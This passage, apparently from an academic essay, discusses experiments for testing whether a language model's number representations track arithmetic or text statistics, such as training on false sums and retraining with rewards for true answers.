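The human studies also show why changing the frequencies is worthwhile. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026), in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, warn that theories based on magnitude and theories based on statistics can make similar predictions. People's performance could therefore correlate with language statistics even if the statistics did not influence it.

### Only the text can change

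In Williams's example of Poland's capital, the fact changes while the text stays the same, so researchers can tell which of the two an answer matches. They can't change a sum in this way, but they can change the text, the model's vectors or the feedback the model receives.

Training a model on a corpus of false sums can show where the geometry of its number representations comes from. If the geometry changes when the sums change, it depends on the text. But text is the model's only source of information about numbers, so we would expect this even if its states represented numbers. A child who learned from a misprinted textbook would also give wrong answers, and we would normally say the child had mistaken beliefs about numbers rather than correct beliefs about the book. To find out whether the model uses the geometry's match to arithmetic or its match to text statistics, researchers have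 to intervene on the vectors.

Feedback can partly substitute for changing the facts. Researchers could train a model on text with false sums and then reward it for true answers, or do the opposite, so that the text and the reward favour different answers. With the software from Marques and colleagues, they could run a simple version by taking a model that has learned false answers to all 81 sums and retraining it on the true answers to some of them. If it then answered the other sums correctly, it would seem to have learned addition as a general rule.

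But in that design the model learns the true answers to all 81 sums before the false ones, so it might only be recovering memorised answers. A stricter experiment would train a model from scratch on text without the true answers to the test sums.
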